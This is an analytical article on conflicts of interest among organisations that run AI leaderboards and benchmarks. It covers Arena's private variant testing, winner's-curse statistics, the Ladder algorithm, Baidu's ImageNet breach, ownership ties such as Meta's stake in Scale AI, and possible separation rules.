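# AI evaluation platforms whose operators also compete or fund competitors

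## Who runs AI tests and what powers they hold

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence models can do and how they fail. Companies, universities and nonprofit groups run leaderboards, test suites and prize programmes, and buyers, investors and regulators rely on the results. Some of the organisations that run these tests also have a stake in who does well, because they enter their own models, sell services to the companies they rank, or share owners or funders with them.

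The *operator* of a test is the organisation that runs it and sets its rules. A *contestant* is an organisation whose model or product the operator ranks or tests. One organisation can be both. A model or product that an operator enters on its own platform is a *house entry*.

### Test suites, voting leaderboards and bounties

A fixed test suite, or benchmark, combines a collection of questions (the *test set*) with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the questions come with labels that separate right answers from wrong ones, a metric turns each model's answers into a number, and the numbers produce a ranking. For example, a model that solves 200 of 500 problems scores 40%. A simple program can check multiple-choice answers, but essays and medical advice need a reader, so many operators use a *judge model*,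 an AI model that grades other models' answers.

A test score loses its meaning if the model's training data contained the questions or answers. This is called *contamination*, and it means the model can recite answers instead of solving the problems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, supplied masked answers from the multiple-choice test MMLU in 57% of cases, well above chance. Operators therefore often keep a *held-out set* of test questions or answers that no contestant has received.

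Secrecy has a drawback. It leaves the curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring, as Wohnig and colleagues point out. It also may not always improve the measurement. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, buyers, funders and regulators in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. When they switched the simulation from public to private tests, scores moved closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks and further from it on a few.

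A voting leaderboard ranks models by users' votes, without an answer key. The best-known one is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them while the names were hidden.

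In a red-team bounty, an operator pays outsiders to break a target it has chosen, such as a chatbot or the filter that guards it. The operator defines what counts as a break, for instance getting the chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. Participants submit attacks, and the operator checks whether each one works a second time and pays according to severity. The contestant is the company whose product is under attack. The result may be a count of successful attacks, or a statement that nobody got through in a given number of hours.

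### From votes to a rating

An *Arena score* is a rating computed from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Each model's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model ten-to-one odds of winning. Nobody observes the ratings directly, so the software searches for the set that makes the recorded wins and losses most probable.

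On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) rated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,507 on a text leaderboard with 427 models and 9.2 million votes. At those ratings, users should prefer Carbon's answer in about 53 votes out of 100, because 1/(1 + 10^((1,507 − 1,527)/400)) is about 0.529. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1,305, the same formula gives Carbon about 78 votes out of 100.

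First and tenth place were 26 points apart, so the leader would win only about 54% of votes against the tenth-placed model. Ten more points would have moved that model up to fifth. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of the same week's rankings, shows a gap of only 7 points between the top two models, with margins of error of ±10 points for the first and ±5 for the second. A small favour from the operator could therefore change which model ranks first, and few users would notice any difference in the answers.

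### What depends on the results

Buyers use scores because they have few other ways to judge a model. Dave and colleagues class an AI model's capability as a credence good, an economist's term for something whose quality the customer cannot directly assess. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that AI labs also consult Arena's rankings before releases and product decisions.

According to Dave and colleagues, investors also direct money towards high scorers, which makes a high score even more valuable. Wohnig and colleagues write that some companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

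Test results also affect safety. Dave and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to use standardised methods to test general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Leading developers have also tied their release decisions to capability thresholds. If a test understates a dangerous ability, a developer may release a model that it would have held back under its own policy. If a bounty operator rejects valid attacks, the product under test looks safer than it is.

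### The operator's powers

An operator holds six powers that a contestant would like to have. They differ in strength from one kind of test to another.

The operator chooses the tasks, and that choice can determine the scores. Wohnig and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models that each solve half of a large pool of problems. If the operator builds the test only from problems that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%, although the two are equally able. A test can also be biased unintentionally. The organisers of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard expert questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, and Wohnig and colleagues argue that this puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. On a voting leaderboard, users write the requests, so the operator chooses only which categories get their own ranking.

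The operator of a test also sees the questions and answers. If it enters its own model, it could train that model on the held-out questions, which no contestant is supposed to have, and then publish an excellent score. The operator of a bounty sees the successful attacks, so if it also sells safety filters, it could repair its own filter weeks before its competitors hear of the weakness. Arena has no answer key, but it does have its users' conversations. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversation data with the developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. An operator could give a favored developer more of this data than it gives others.

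The operator's third power is deciding who may test models privately and how often. Arena lets a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. The model stays in the pool until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, and Arena reports the result only to the developer. Developers may test several versions this way, called *private variants*, "subject to our system's constraints". Testing N variants and publishing only the highest score is called *best-of-N selection*. An operator could abuse this power by allowing one lab forty variants and its rival two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported undisclosed private testing by a small group of favoured providers on Chatbot Arena. The operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such tests raise scores very little.

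The operator of a voting leaderboard decides which models face each other and how often. Arena samples public models at roughly equal rates, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in the version of Arena's policy dated 30 April, lists extra sampling of new and leading models as an example. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the ratings, but models with fewer votes still have wider margins of error. In the November table, a model with 84,188 votes had a margin of ±3 points and one with 4,262 votes had ±10. An operator could give a rival's new model so few battles that it reaches the 1,000-vote minimum weeks late and then appears with a wide margin of error.

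Operators have discretion over grading when the right answer is debatable. They pick the judge model, write its instructions, and decide which votes look fraudulent. They can also change the scoring formula. On 12 October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena revised how it calculates one component score on its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and renamed the score from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability. Operators have ordinary reasons to make such changes, and Arena disclosed this one publicly. An operator could abuse this power by computing the ranking under several formulas and adopting the one that favours its own entry.

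The operator decides what to publish and what to remove. Arena reserves the right to retire models from its battles, for example when a developer releases a newer version or when several other developers offer cheaper and strictly better models. It publishes a list of retired models. It also removes a model from the leaderboard if the developer cuts off access within 30 days. A self-interested operator could withhold a competitor's score until after its own product launch. In a bounty, it could rule an embarrassing attack out of scope and use a confidentiality clause to stop the finder from disclosing it.

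### Ties between operators and contestants

An operator has a reason to misuse these powers if it gains from a contestant's success. The most direct tie is the house entry, where the operator ranks itself. Ownership is nearly as direct, since a contestant that owns all or part of an operator can appoint its directors or replace its managers. Funding is a looser tie because a funder may have no vote, but an operator that hopes for a second grant has reason to please the funder. OpenAI, for instance, paid for the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and then advertised its own model's score on it, as Branford and Kraft recount.

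Arena says that it supports itself by offering evaluations to "enterprises, model labs, and developers", so some of its customers also compete in its rankings. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue of this paid service at $100 million in June. Customers whose models are ranked may expect favours, but every customer also pays for a ranking that outsiders believe, so an operator that visibly sold places would soon damage its own business.

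Shared investors are the hardest tie to see from outside. A venture capital firm with stakes in both an operator and a company whose models it tests profits if the operator helps that company, even if the two never deal with each other. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures jointly led Arena's October funding round, which valued Arena at $3.1 billion. Such an investment creates a tie only if the investor also has a stake in a company the operator tests.

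Each of these ties gives the operator a *conflict of interest*, meaning that it would gain by favouring someone. The operator engages in *self-dealing* only when it uses its powers to benefit itself, its owners, its funders or its customers. An exchange whose sister company trades on it has a conflict of interest from its first day. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, went on to self-dealing when its managers let its sister company use customers' money.

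A share register or an invoice can establish that an operator has a conflict of interest, but establishing self-dealing requires records of what the operator did, such as how many private tests it granted each lab or what data it used to train its own competing model. A lopsided ranking is not enough to prove self-dealing, because a benchmark's designers can favour particular models unintentionally. An operator with a clean record still has a conflict of interest, because it keeps both its motive and its powers.

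### Families of separation rule

A *separation rule* is any rule meant to keep an operator's powers apart from a contestant's interests. There are seven main families:

- A structural ban forbids one organisation to be both operator and contestant.
- An ownership limit caps the share of an operator that a contestant, or an investor in one, may hold.
- An information barrier lets one organisation hold both roles but stops data, such as held-out questions, from passing between them.
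- Equal access means that every contestant gets private tests, data and traffic on the same terms.
- Disclosure requires the operator to publish its ties, its use of its powers, or both.
- Under outside verification, someone with no stake in the result checks the operator's work.
- With payment through a neutral pool, contestants pay into a common fund and a third party chooses and pays the evaluator.

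Structural bans, ownership limits and neutral pools remove or weaken an operator's motive to misuse its powers, while information barriers and equal access only restrict particular powers. An information barrier doesn't prevent biased grading, and equal access to private tests doesn't prevent a leaked answer key, so the choice of rule depends on which power worries people most. Operators can also combine these rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body of third-party evaluators, has proposed conditions that cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal.

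Disclosure and outside verification make misuse easier to catch, but how much they help depends on what outsiders can see. LMArena published the code behind all its leaderboards as *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can check the calculations. However, it releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders cannot recompute every current score. Wohnig and colleagues propose a check that would work for secret tests. Before the test, its creators publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the content but changes if anyone alters a word. Afterwards they reveal a random part of the test, and other reviewers compare it with the fingerprint. The method would expose an operator who rewrote questions after seeing the results, but not one who had shared them with someone beforehand.

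## What private access is worth in theory

Suppose a developer uses best-of-N selection on N identical copies of one model. Any difference between the copies' scores is luck, so choosing the highest makes the published score too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and its size is easy to calculate.

### Picking the luckiest copy

Let μ be the model's true rating and s the standard error of a measured score, which is the typical size of its random error. Copy number i then scores

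score(i) = μ + s × z(i)

where the z(i) are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average the best copy scores μ + s × e(N), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N such draws. For two copies e(N) is 1/√π, or about 0.56. It is 1.54 for ten copies and 2.00 for 27, which is how many variants Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The first few copies bring most of the gain, since e(N) never exceeds √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly.

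Converting this into Arena points requires a value for s. Under the Bradley-Terry model, n votes against equally strong opponents give a standard error of about 347/√n points, ignoring ties. With 4,262 votes, s is 5.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±10. Arena published the same margin in November for a model with that many votes. With 1,200 votes, slightly more than Arena's minimum of 1,000, s is 10 points.

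| Copies tested | e(N) | Gain at 1,200 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each | Gain at 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points | 9.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points | 12.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points | 14.3 points | 7.8 points |

A gain of 20 points matters at the top of Arena's table, where 26 points separated first place from tenth in November. Leads there can depend on very few votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that deleting five votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, or reversing three, changed the top-ranked model. They searched for the most influential votes, so accidental losses would rarely have this effect, but an operator that decides which votes look fraudulent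 could do the same search.

Fixed test suites also have a winner's curse, even without private testing. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The bias comes from the limited number of tasks, so keeping the tasks secret does not remove it, but quadrupling their number would halve it.

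Private testing on a fixed suite gains less than the table suggests, because all the variants answer the same questions. If the questions happen to suit one variant, they probably suit its siblings. When the variants' scores have correlation ρ, the developer can select only on the part of the error that they do not share, and the gain becomes

s × √(1 − ρ) × e(N)

With a correlation of 0.56, for example, 27 variants gain 1.3 standard errors instead of 2.0. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation. On Arena, each variant meets different users and requests, so the errors are close to independent and the table applies almost fully.

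Outsiders usually know neither the number of variants nor their correlation. Yang and Chen therefore calculated how many hidden variants a contestant could have tested before its published lead stopped being good evidence. They got 13 to 17 for the first-placed model on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, using the simplest form of their test and correlations they had measured in public model families. More cautious forms of the test gave lower numbers. Even assuming no hidden testing, 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers were within the noise. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask each contestant for the number of candidates it tested and a record showing that it fixed the list before seeing any results.

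### What fades and what lasts

On a voting leaderboard, luck wears off. Suppose the developer picks its copy after m votes, with a bias of B points. After the release, n new voters judge the model, and their votes owe nothing to the earlier luck. The combined score is a weighted average:

[m × (μ + B) + n × μ] / (m + n) = μ + B × m/(m + n)

If a developer tested 27 copies with 1,200 votes each, its score would start 20 points too high. The error would fall to 10 points after 1,200 fresh votes and to 2 points after 10,800. Arena announced in 2025 that it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In this example, the score would still be 7.5 points too high when Arena stopped marking it as provisional. Arena could remove the error immediately by discarding all votes from before the release.

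The formula assumes that fresh votes keep coming. A fixed test gets no new questions unless the operator writes them, so its bias remains. Even on a voting leaderboard, the developer may get most of the benefit in the first week, when journalists report the new model's rank.

Developers rarely test identical copies, though. They test versions that differ in training data or tuning, and some of these really are better than others. Let t be the standard deviation of the versions' true ratings. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the winner's expected lead over the average version is

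e(N) × √(s² + t²)

A share of that lead equal to t²/(s² + t²) is real, and the rest is luck. If s is 10 points, t is 20 points and there are 27 versions, the winner leads by about 45 points. About 36 of those points would remain however many new votes were added, and the other 9 would disappear as new votes came in.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, defends the lasting part of the gain by arguing that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Users do prefer the winning version, so the ranking is correct in that sense. But a rival with no private tests has to choose among its own versions by other means. If those means are no better than chance at picking the version Arena's voters prefer, the rival misses out on those 36 points, even if its models are just as good on average. Arena's argument therefore supports private testing on equal terms, but not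 private testing for only a few developers.

The two sides in the Arena dispute quoted very different gains, largely because they assumed different values of t. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Since e(20) is 1.87, this implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which would require a standard deviation of 65.) Arena simulated identical models, so t was zero, and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above.

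Arena correctly objects in its note that the larger figure depends entirely on the variance the critics chose, but the smaller figure depends just as much on setting t to zero. The real value depends on the private variants' ratings, which only Arena and the developers have.

### How scores reveal a hidden test

On a fixed test with a secret answer key, repeated scoring does more than help a developer choose between versions. Each score also gives away a little about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers that anyone could carry out without reading a single question:

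1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists you kept.

Each kept list agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list for a test with 4,000 questions scores 57% after 400 random submissions and 61% after 1,000, though the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard, the final list did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

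Kaggle, which runs machine-learning contests, splits its hidden test for this reason. One part supplies the public leaderboard scores during the contest, and the other decides the final ranking. The split protects the prizes, but public scores can still be inflated and mislead contestants who trust them. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a Kaggle entrant's own record of misleading public scores. The entrant's best model scored 0.860 on the private part but only 0.844 on the public part, where other submissions scored up to 0.856, so choosing by public score would have meant discarding the best model.

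Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder algorithm, shows a team a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by more than a step size set by the operator, say 0.01. If a team's best error rate so far is 0.200 and its next submission gets 0.195, the team sees 0.200 again. If the next one gets 0.183, the team sees 0.18, because the algorithm also rounds to the nearest step. Error rates run from 0 to 1, so with this step size a team can see at most about a hundred improvements, however often it submits. The random lists in the attack mostly fail to beat the previous best, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

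The guarantee covers any strategy a team might use, including one that adapts to every score. For k submissions on a test of n questions, and with a suitable step size, the best score on display will with high probability differ from the true performance of the team's best submission by no more than a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Under ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. On a test of 4,000 questions, ignoring constants, this is already 0.5 at a thousand submissions. The Ladder's error limit is 0.16 at a thousand submissions and only 0.18 at a million. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

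The limit of 0.16 describes the worst case. An error that large would make the scores useless for ranking close competitors, but in the simulated attack the Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its step size automatically, by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error over the previous best. They also ran this version on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest with 200 teams, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, so an operator would lose little by adopting it.

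The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. The Ladder also doesn't prevent the operator, which has the answer key, from privately giving exact scores to a contestant it favors.

### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

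The ImageNet challenge, a leading image recognition contest, used a simpler defence, limiting each team to two submissions per week. In June 2015 the organisers reported that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, including more than 40 in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015). Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft (The Register, 2015).

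The organisers said this could give a team two advantages. It could pick the best of many similar entries, and it could use results on the test data to decide which methods to develop further.

The winner's curse formula gives a rough ceiling for the first advantage. The hidden test had 100,000 images, according to the blog Zbigatron, so the standard error of a 4.58% error rate is about 0.066 percentage points. The luckiest of 200 equally good entries with independent errors would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is less than Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The gain from luck would be much smaller if the entries were similar networks, because these tend to fail on the same images. Luck alone probably does not explain the lead. The second advantage has no such ceiling, because 200 rounds of feedback may have led the team to methods that happened to suit those images.

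The organisers told the team that its results were not comparable with anyone else's, and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. Ren Wu, who signed the team's apology, argued that the limit applied to each person, so a team of five could have submitted about 260 times. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes this defence and calls it weak because it would reward anyone who recruited more co-authors. Baidu later said that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed a member of the team, as the South China Morning Post reported. Any cap on submissions or private tests should therefore explicitly apply to a whole organisation, however many people or accounts it has.

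Baidu was a contestant and broke the operator's rule. An operator could give a favoured contestant the same advantages by raising its limit, without any breach to detect.

### Lessons from marketplaces that sell their own goods

Economists have studied a similar conflict of interest in online shopping, where companies such as Amazon run a marketplace and also sell their own products on it. The owner can place its products higher in the search results (called self-preferencing) and copy whatever sells well. The obvious remedy is to ban companies from both running a marketplace and selling on it.

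*Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) models this choice and finds that a structural ban can leave buyers worse off, even if the owner would otherwise copy products and favour its own. The main reason is that a ban removes competition from the owner's products. Suppose one seller offers the only good kettle for $50. The marketplace owner introduces its own at $40, and the seller cuts its price to $42. A structural ban takes the $40 kettle away and lets the seller go back to $50.

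Favouritism and copying do harm buyers. If the owner hides the better kettle on page three, shoppers buy a worse one, and if it copies every new design within a month, sellers may stop designing. In the scenarios that Hagiu and colleagues consider most realistic, preventing these two practices but letting the owner keep selling produces better results than a structural ban, because buyers keep the extra competitor and sellers still have a reason to invent.

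Later work gives more qualified support to banning favouritism. *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that favouritism also discourages sellers from entering a market that already has too many. An owner banned from favouring its own goods might raise its commission instead, which could drive away too many sellers and hurt buyers. In other cases the ban encourages more sellers to take part, and total welfare rises. *Regulating Platform Bias* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats fees and favouritism as substitutes, so a rule against one can lead the owner to rely more on the other.

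The case against a structural ban is weaker for leaderboards than for marketplaces. A marketplace owner that sells its own products helps shoppers by lowering prices, but ranking an operator's own model on its leaderboard doesn't lower prices. A company can sell its model without also ranking it. Still, a ban could eliminate some useful tests, because an AI developer that had to choose would probably keep its models and stop publishing tests.

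The comparison with marketplaces is more direct for copying. A marketplace owner learns from sales data which products to imitate, and an evaluation operator with its own product can learn in the same way from users' conversations with a contestant's model or from the attacks submitted to a bounty.

The biggest difference between marketplaces and leaderboards is in enforcement. Hagiu and colleagues compare a structural ban with policies that succeed in preventing favouritism and copying. Effective enforcement is at least plausible on a marketplace, since shoppers can see the search results, compare prices and return a bad product. People consult a leaderboard because they cannot easily judge the models themselves, so they are poorly placed to notice a biased ranking. To detect the bias, someone would have to inspect the operator's logs. If nobody can, a rule against favouritism may achieve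 very little, and the structural ban looks better than it does in the marketplace model.

The argument about fees partly applies, because an operator that can no longer exchange favours might charge more for private tests, which small developers might then be unable to afford. Something close to crowding also happens, because every model added to a voting leaderboard takes votes away from the others and widens their margins of error.

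### Competition when the top is crowded

An operator's choices can also affect what developers build in the first place. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, published in November, modelled developers who divide their investment among several skills, such as mathematics and coding. Each developer wants to maximise

(weighted average chance of beating a rival) − (cost of investment)

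where each skill has a weight that says how much it counts. The researchers looked for equilibria, meaning situations in which no developer could do better by changing its own investment.

Developers with the same strengths can end up with nearly the same mix of skills, while those with different strengths may specialise. In one example with two developers and two equally weighted skills, each developer is four times as productive in one skill as in the other. One equilibrium has each developer investing only in its strong skill.

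In Raman and colleagues' game, the developers are the only players and the weights are fixed, but on a real test suite the operator sets the weights. Suppose the operator in the same example raises the weight of the first skill from 50% to 90%. The second developer's strong skill then counts for only 10%. A unit of investment in that skill adds at most 0.025 to the developer's chance of winning and costs 0.056, so the developer would stop investing in it. An operator whose own model was strong in the first skill could therefore weaken a competitor without changing any scores, and could defend the new weights as a judgement about what users need.

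Raman and colleagues also examined data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many different models. Developers improved fastest in the categories where they lagged, although they kept some of their particular strengths. The gaps between leading models also shrank over time, so preferential treatment that adds 10 or 20 points to a model's score moves it past more competitors.

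## Public records of who owns, funds and pays the test operators

Most ties between operators and contestants are public. Companies announce their funding rounds, nonprofits list their donors, and AI developers put their names on the benchmarks they publish. Few of the best-known operators have no such ties.

### Operators that rank their own models

Google has owned Kaggle, the machine-learning contest site, since 2017. Kaggle also hosts leaderboards for language models, including Google's Gemini models. One leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, tests whether a model's answers stick to a document it has been given. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, launched it in December 2024. Google wrote the questions, keeps about half of them secret and enters its own models. A Gemini model ranked first at launch.

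According to Google's announcement, three judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, score every answer, and the leaderboard averages their scores to reduce the effect of biased grading. If the Gemini judge gave Gemini six points too many, the average would rise by only two. But averaging can't correct a biased choice of questions or stop Gemini's developers from seeing the secret half.

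Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play games against each other, gives the operator less discretion because the rules determine who wins. In its first chess tournament, in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, in the final. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

OpenAI's own benchmarks have a mixed record. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 60%, followed by Grok 3 at 54%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses, but doctors had written the criteria, and OpenAI reported that the model's grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched each other.

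GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the best-known case of an operator ranking a rival first. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) describes it as a test of economically valuable work in 44 occupations, graded by human experts. The experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. According to OpenAI's paper, they rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, OpenAI's best model.

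Two earlier OpenAI benchmarks that year had similar results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) and PaperBench (reproducing AI research papers). OpenAI chose the tasks and the grading method for all three tests and could have withheld any of them. It published them even though a competitor's model came first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies build benchmarks only to make themselves look good.

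The results don't rule out an advantage that develops more slowly. In December 2025, less than three months after the GDPval paper, OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 and advertised a score of 70.9% on the same test, ahead of its rivals. The model may simply have been better at office work. But a company that designs a test knows before anyone else what earns a high score, and it can start improving its models on those tasks before competitors see the paper. OpenAI reduced this head start somewhat by releasing 220 of the tasks.

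An operator's own model can also benefit from careful setup. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same open model through two hosting companies on the same 128 office tasks, and it scored 26.12 through one and 62.25 through the other. The first host refused requests with more than four images, though some tasks needed thirteen. The second cut off long answers. An operator knows exactly how to run its own model, but if it runs a competitor's model carelessly, that model loses points even when no one has changed the answer key.

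Prompts also affect test scores. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Micah Hill-Smith recalled that Google had used an unusual set of worked examples to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra past GPT-4 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Hill-Smith co-founded Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, and gave this as one reason the company runs every test itself.

Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, mixes these interests even more closely, because it sells access to other companies' models and also trains its own, called Composer. When it introduced Composer in October 2025, it published scores on Cursor Bench, an internal test built from its engineers' requests. The chart grouped competing models into classes such as "Fast Frontier", so readers couldn't see each model's score. Cursor did acknowledge that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Composer. Nobody outside the company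 could rerun the test, though it may be a very good guide to how models perform inside Cursor.

### House entries that serve as baselines

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests in which AI bots predict real events, and it enters its own bots. These are simple programs that ask various companies' models the contest questions, and they serve as a baseline for other entrants. In early 2025 a Metaculus bot built on OpenAI's o1 came first. Metaculus publishes the code of its template bot, and its contest rules make its own bots ineligible for prizes.

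The conflict of interest is mild because Metaculus doesn't sell the models behind its bots, and forecasts are judged against actual events. Metaculus still has some discretion, since it writes the questions and rules on unclear outcomes. Under the ban on prizes, its bots can't win money but can still bring it publicity.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard until 2025 while also releasing small models of its own. Its owners include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce, which also make models and invested in its $235 million funding round in 2023. The leaderboard's main safeguard was that anyone could download the models, questions and testing code and repeat the measurement. That makes false scores easy to expose, but public questions are also more likely to end up in models' training data.

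ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. Two of its founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also founded Ndea, a company that aims to build artificial general intelligence. Ndea therefore has an interest in the ability that ARC-AGI measures, and its founders help run the foundation that keeps the tests' secret questions. Both organisations were announced in January 2025.

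ARC Prize holds its annual contest on Kaggle. Under Kaggle's standard contest rules, officers and employees of the sponsor and its affiliates may take part but can't win prizes. The prize ban applies to Chollet and Knoop as directors of the foundation. It applies to other Ndea staff only if Ndea counts as the foundation's affiliate, which is debatable because having the same founders is not the same as having the same owners. Ndea may therefore compete, but possibly not for prize money. The rule doesn't cover the foundation's separate leaderboard for commercial models, which ranks them but awards no prize.

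### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Scale sells training data to AI companies and also runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank models, including those of Meta's competitors, on private test sets. Its founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board. Meta's shares carry no votes, so it has no formal power to replace Scale's managers, but it would still profit from Scale's success.

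Soon after Meta took a non-voting stake in Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop buying from it. OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale, a process it had begun before the deal. The customers worried that Meta might learn about their research from the data they ordered. Scale replied that it remained independent and would protect customers' data. These reactions show that the companies with the most to lose thought even a non-voting stake could harm them, though they are not evidence that Meta received any customer's information.

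An operator can buy access to a released model like any other customer, so a lab can't leave a leaderboard as easily as it can drop a supplier. This makes the leaderboard's own rules more important. Under SEAL's main published rule, a model can appear on a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. After that, the developer could have found the questions in its usage logs and trained on them. Scale wrote this rule with contestants in mind, before Meta's investment. It doesn't stop an owner from getting the questions directly, and neither the rule nor Scale's later assurances keep Meta's models off the leaderboards. A structural ban or an ownership limit would have applied to the investment itself.

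Scale continued to publish tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark released in September 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 led with scores of about 23%. These results show no sign of favouritism towards Meta, but Meta had no comparable coding model at the time, so Scale had little opportunity to favour it. Scale's tests also reach people who never look at its leaderboards. It built *Humanity's Last Exam* with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version of that exam, HLE-Diamond, among the nine tests in the company's main index.

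### Arena's customers

Arena does not enter a model of its own. Its ties come from its customers and investors, and both grew very fast. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives companies detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to a model, samples of the feedback data and guaranteed delivery dates. Annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million in June 2026.

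Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and warns that even the appearance of bias could hurt Arena's business.

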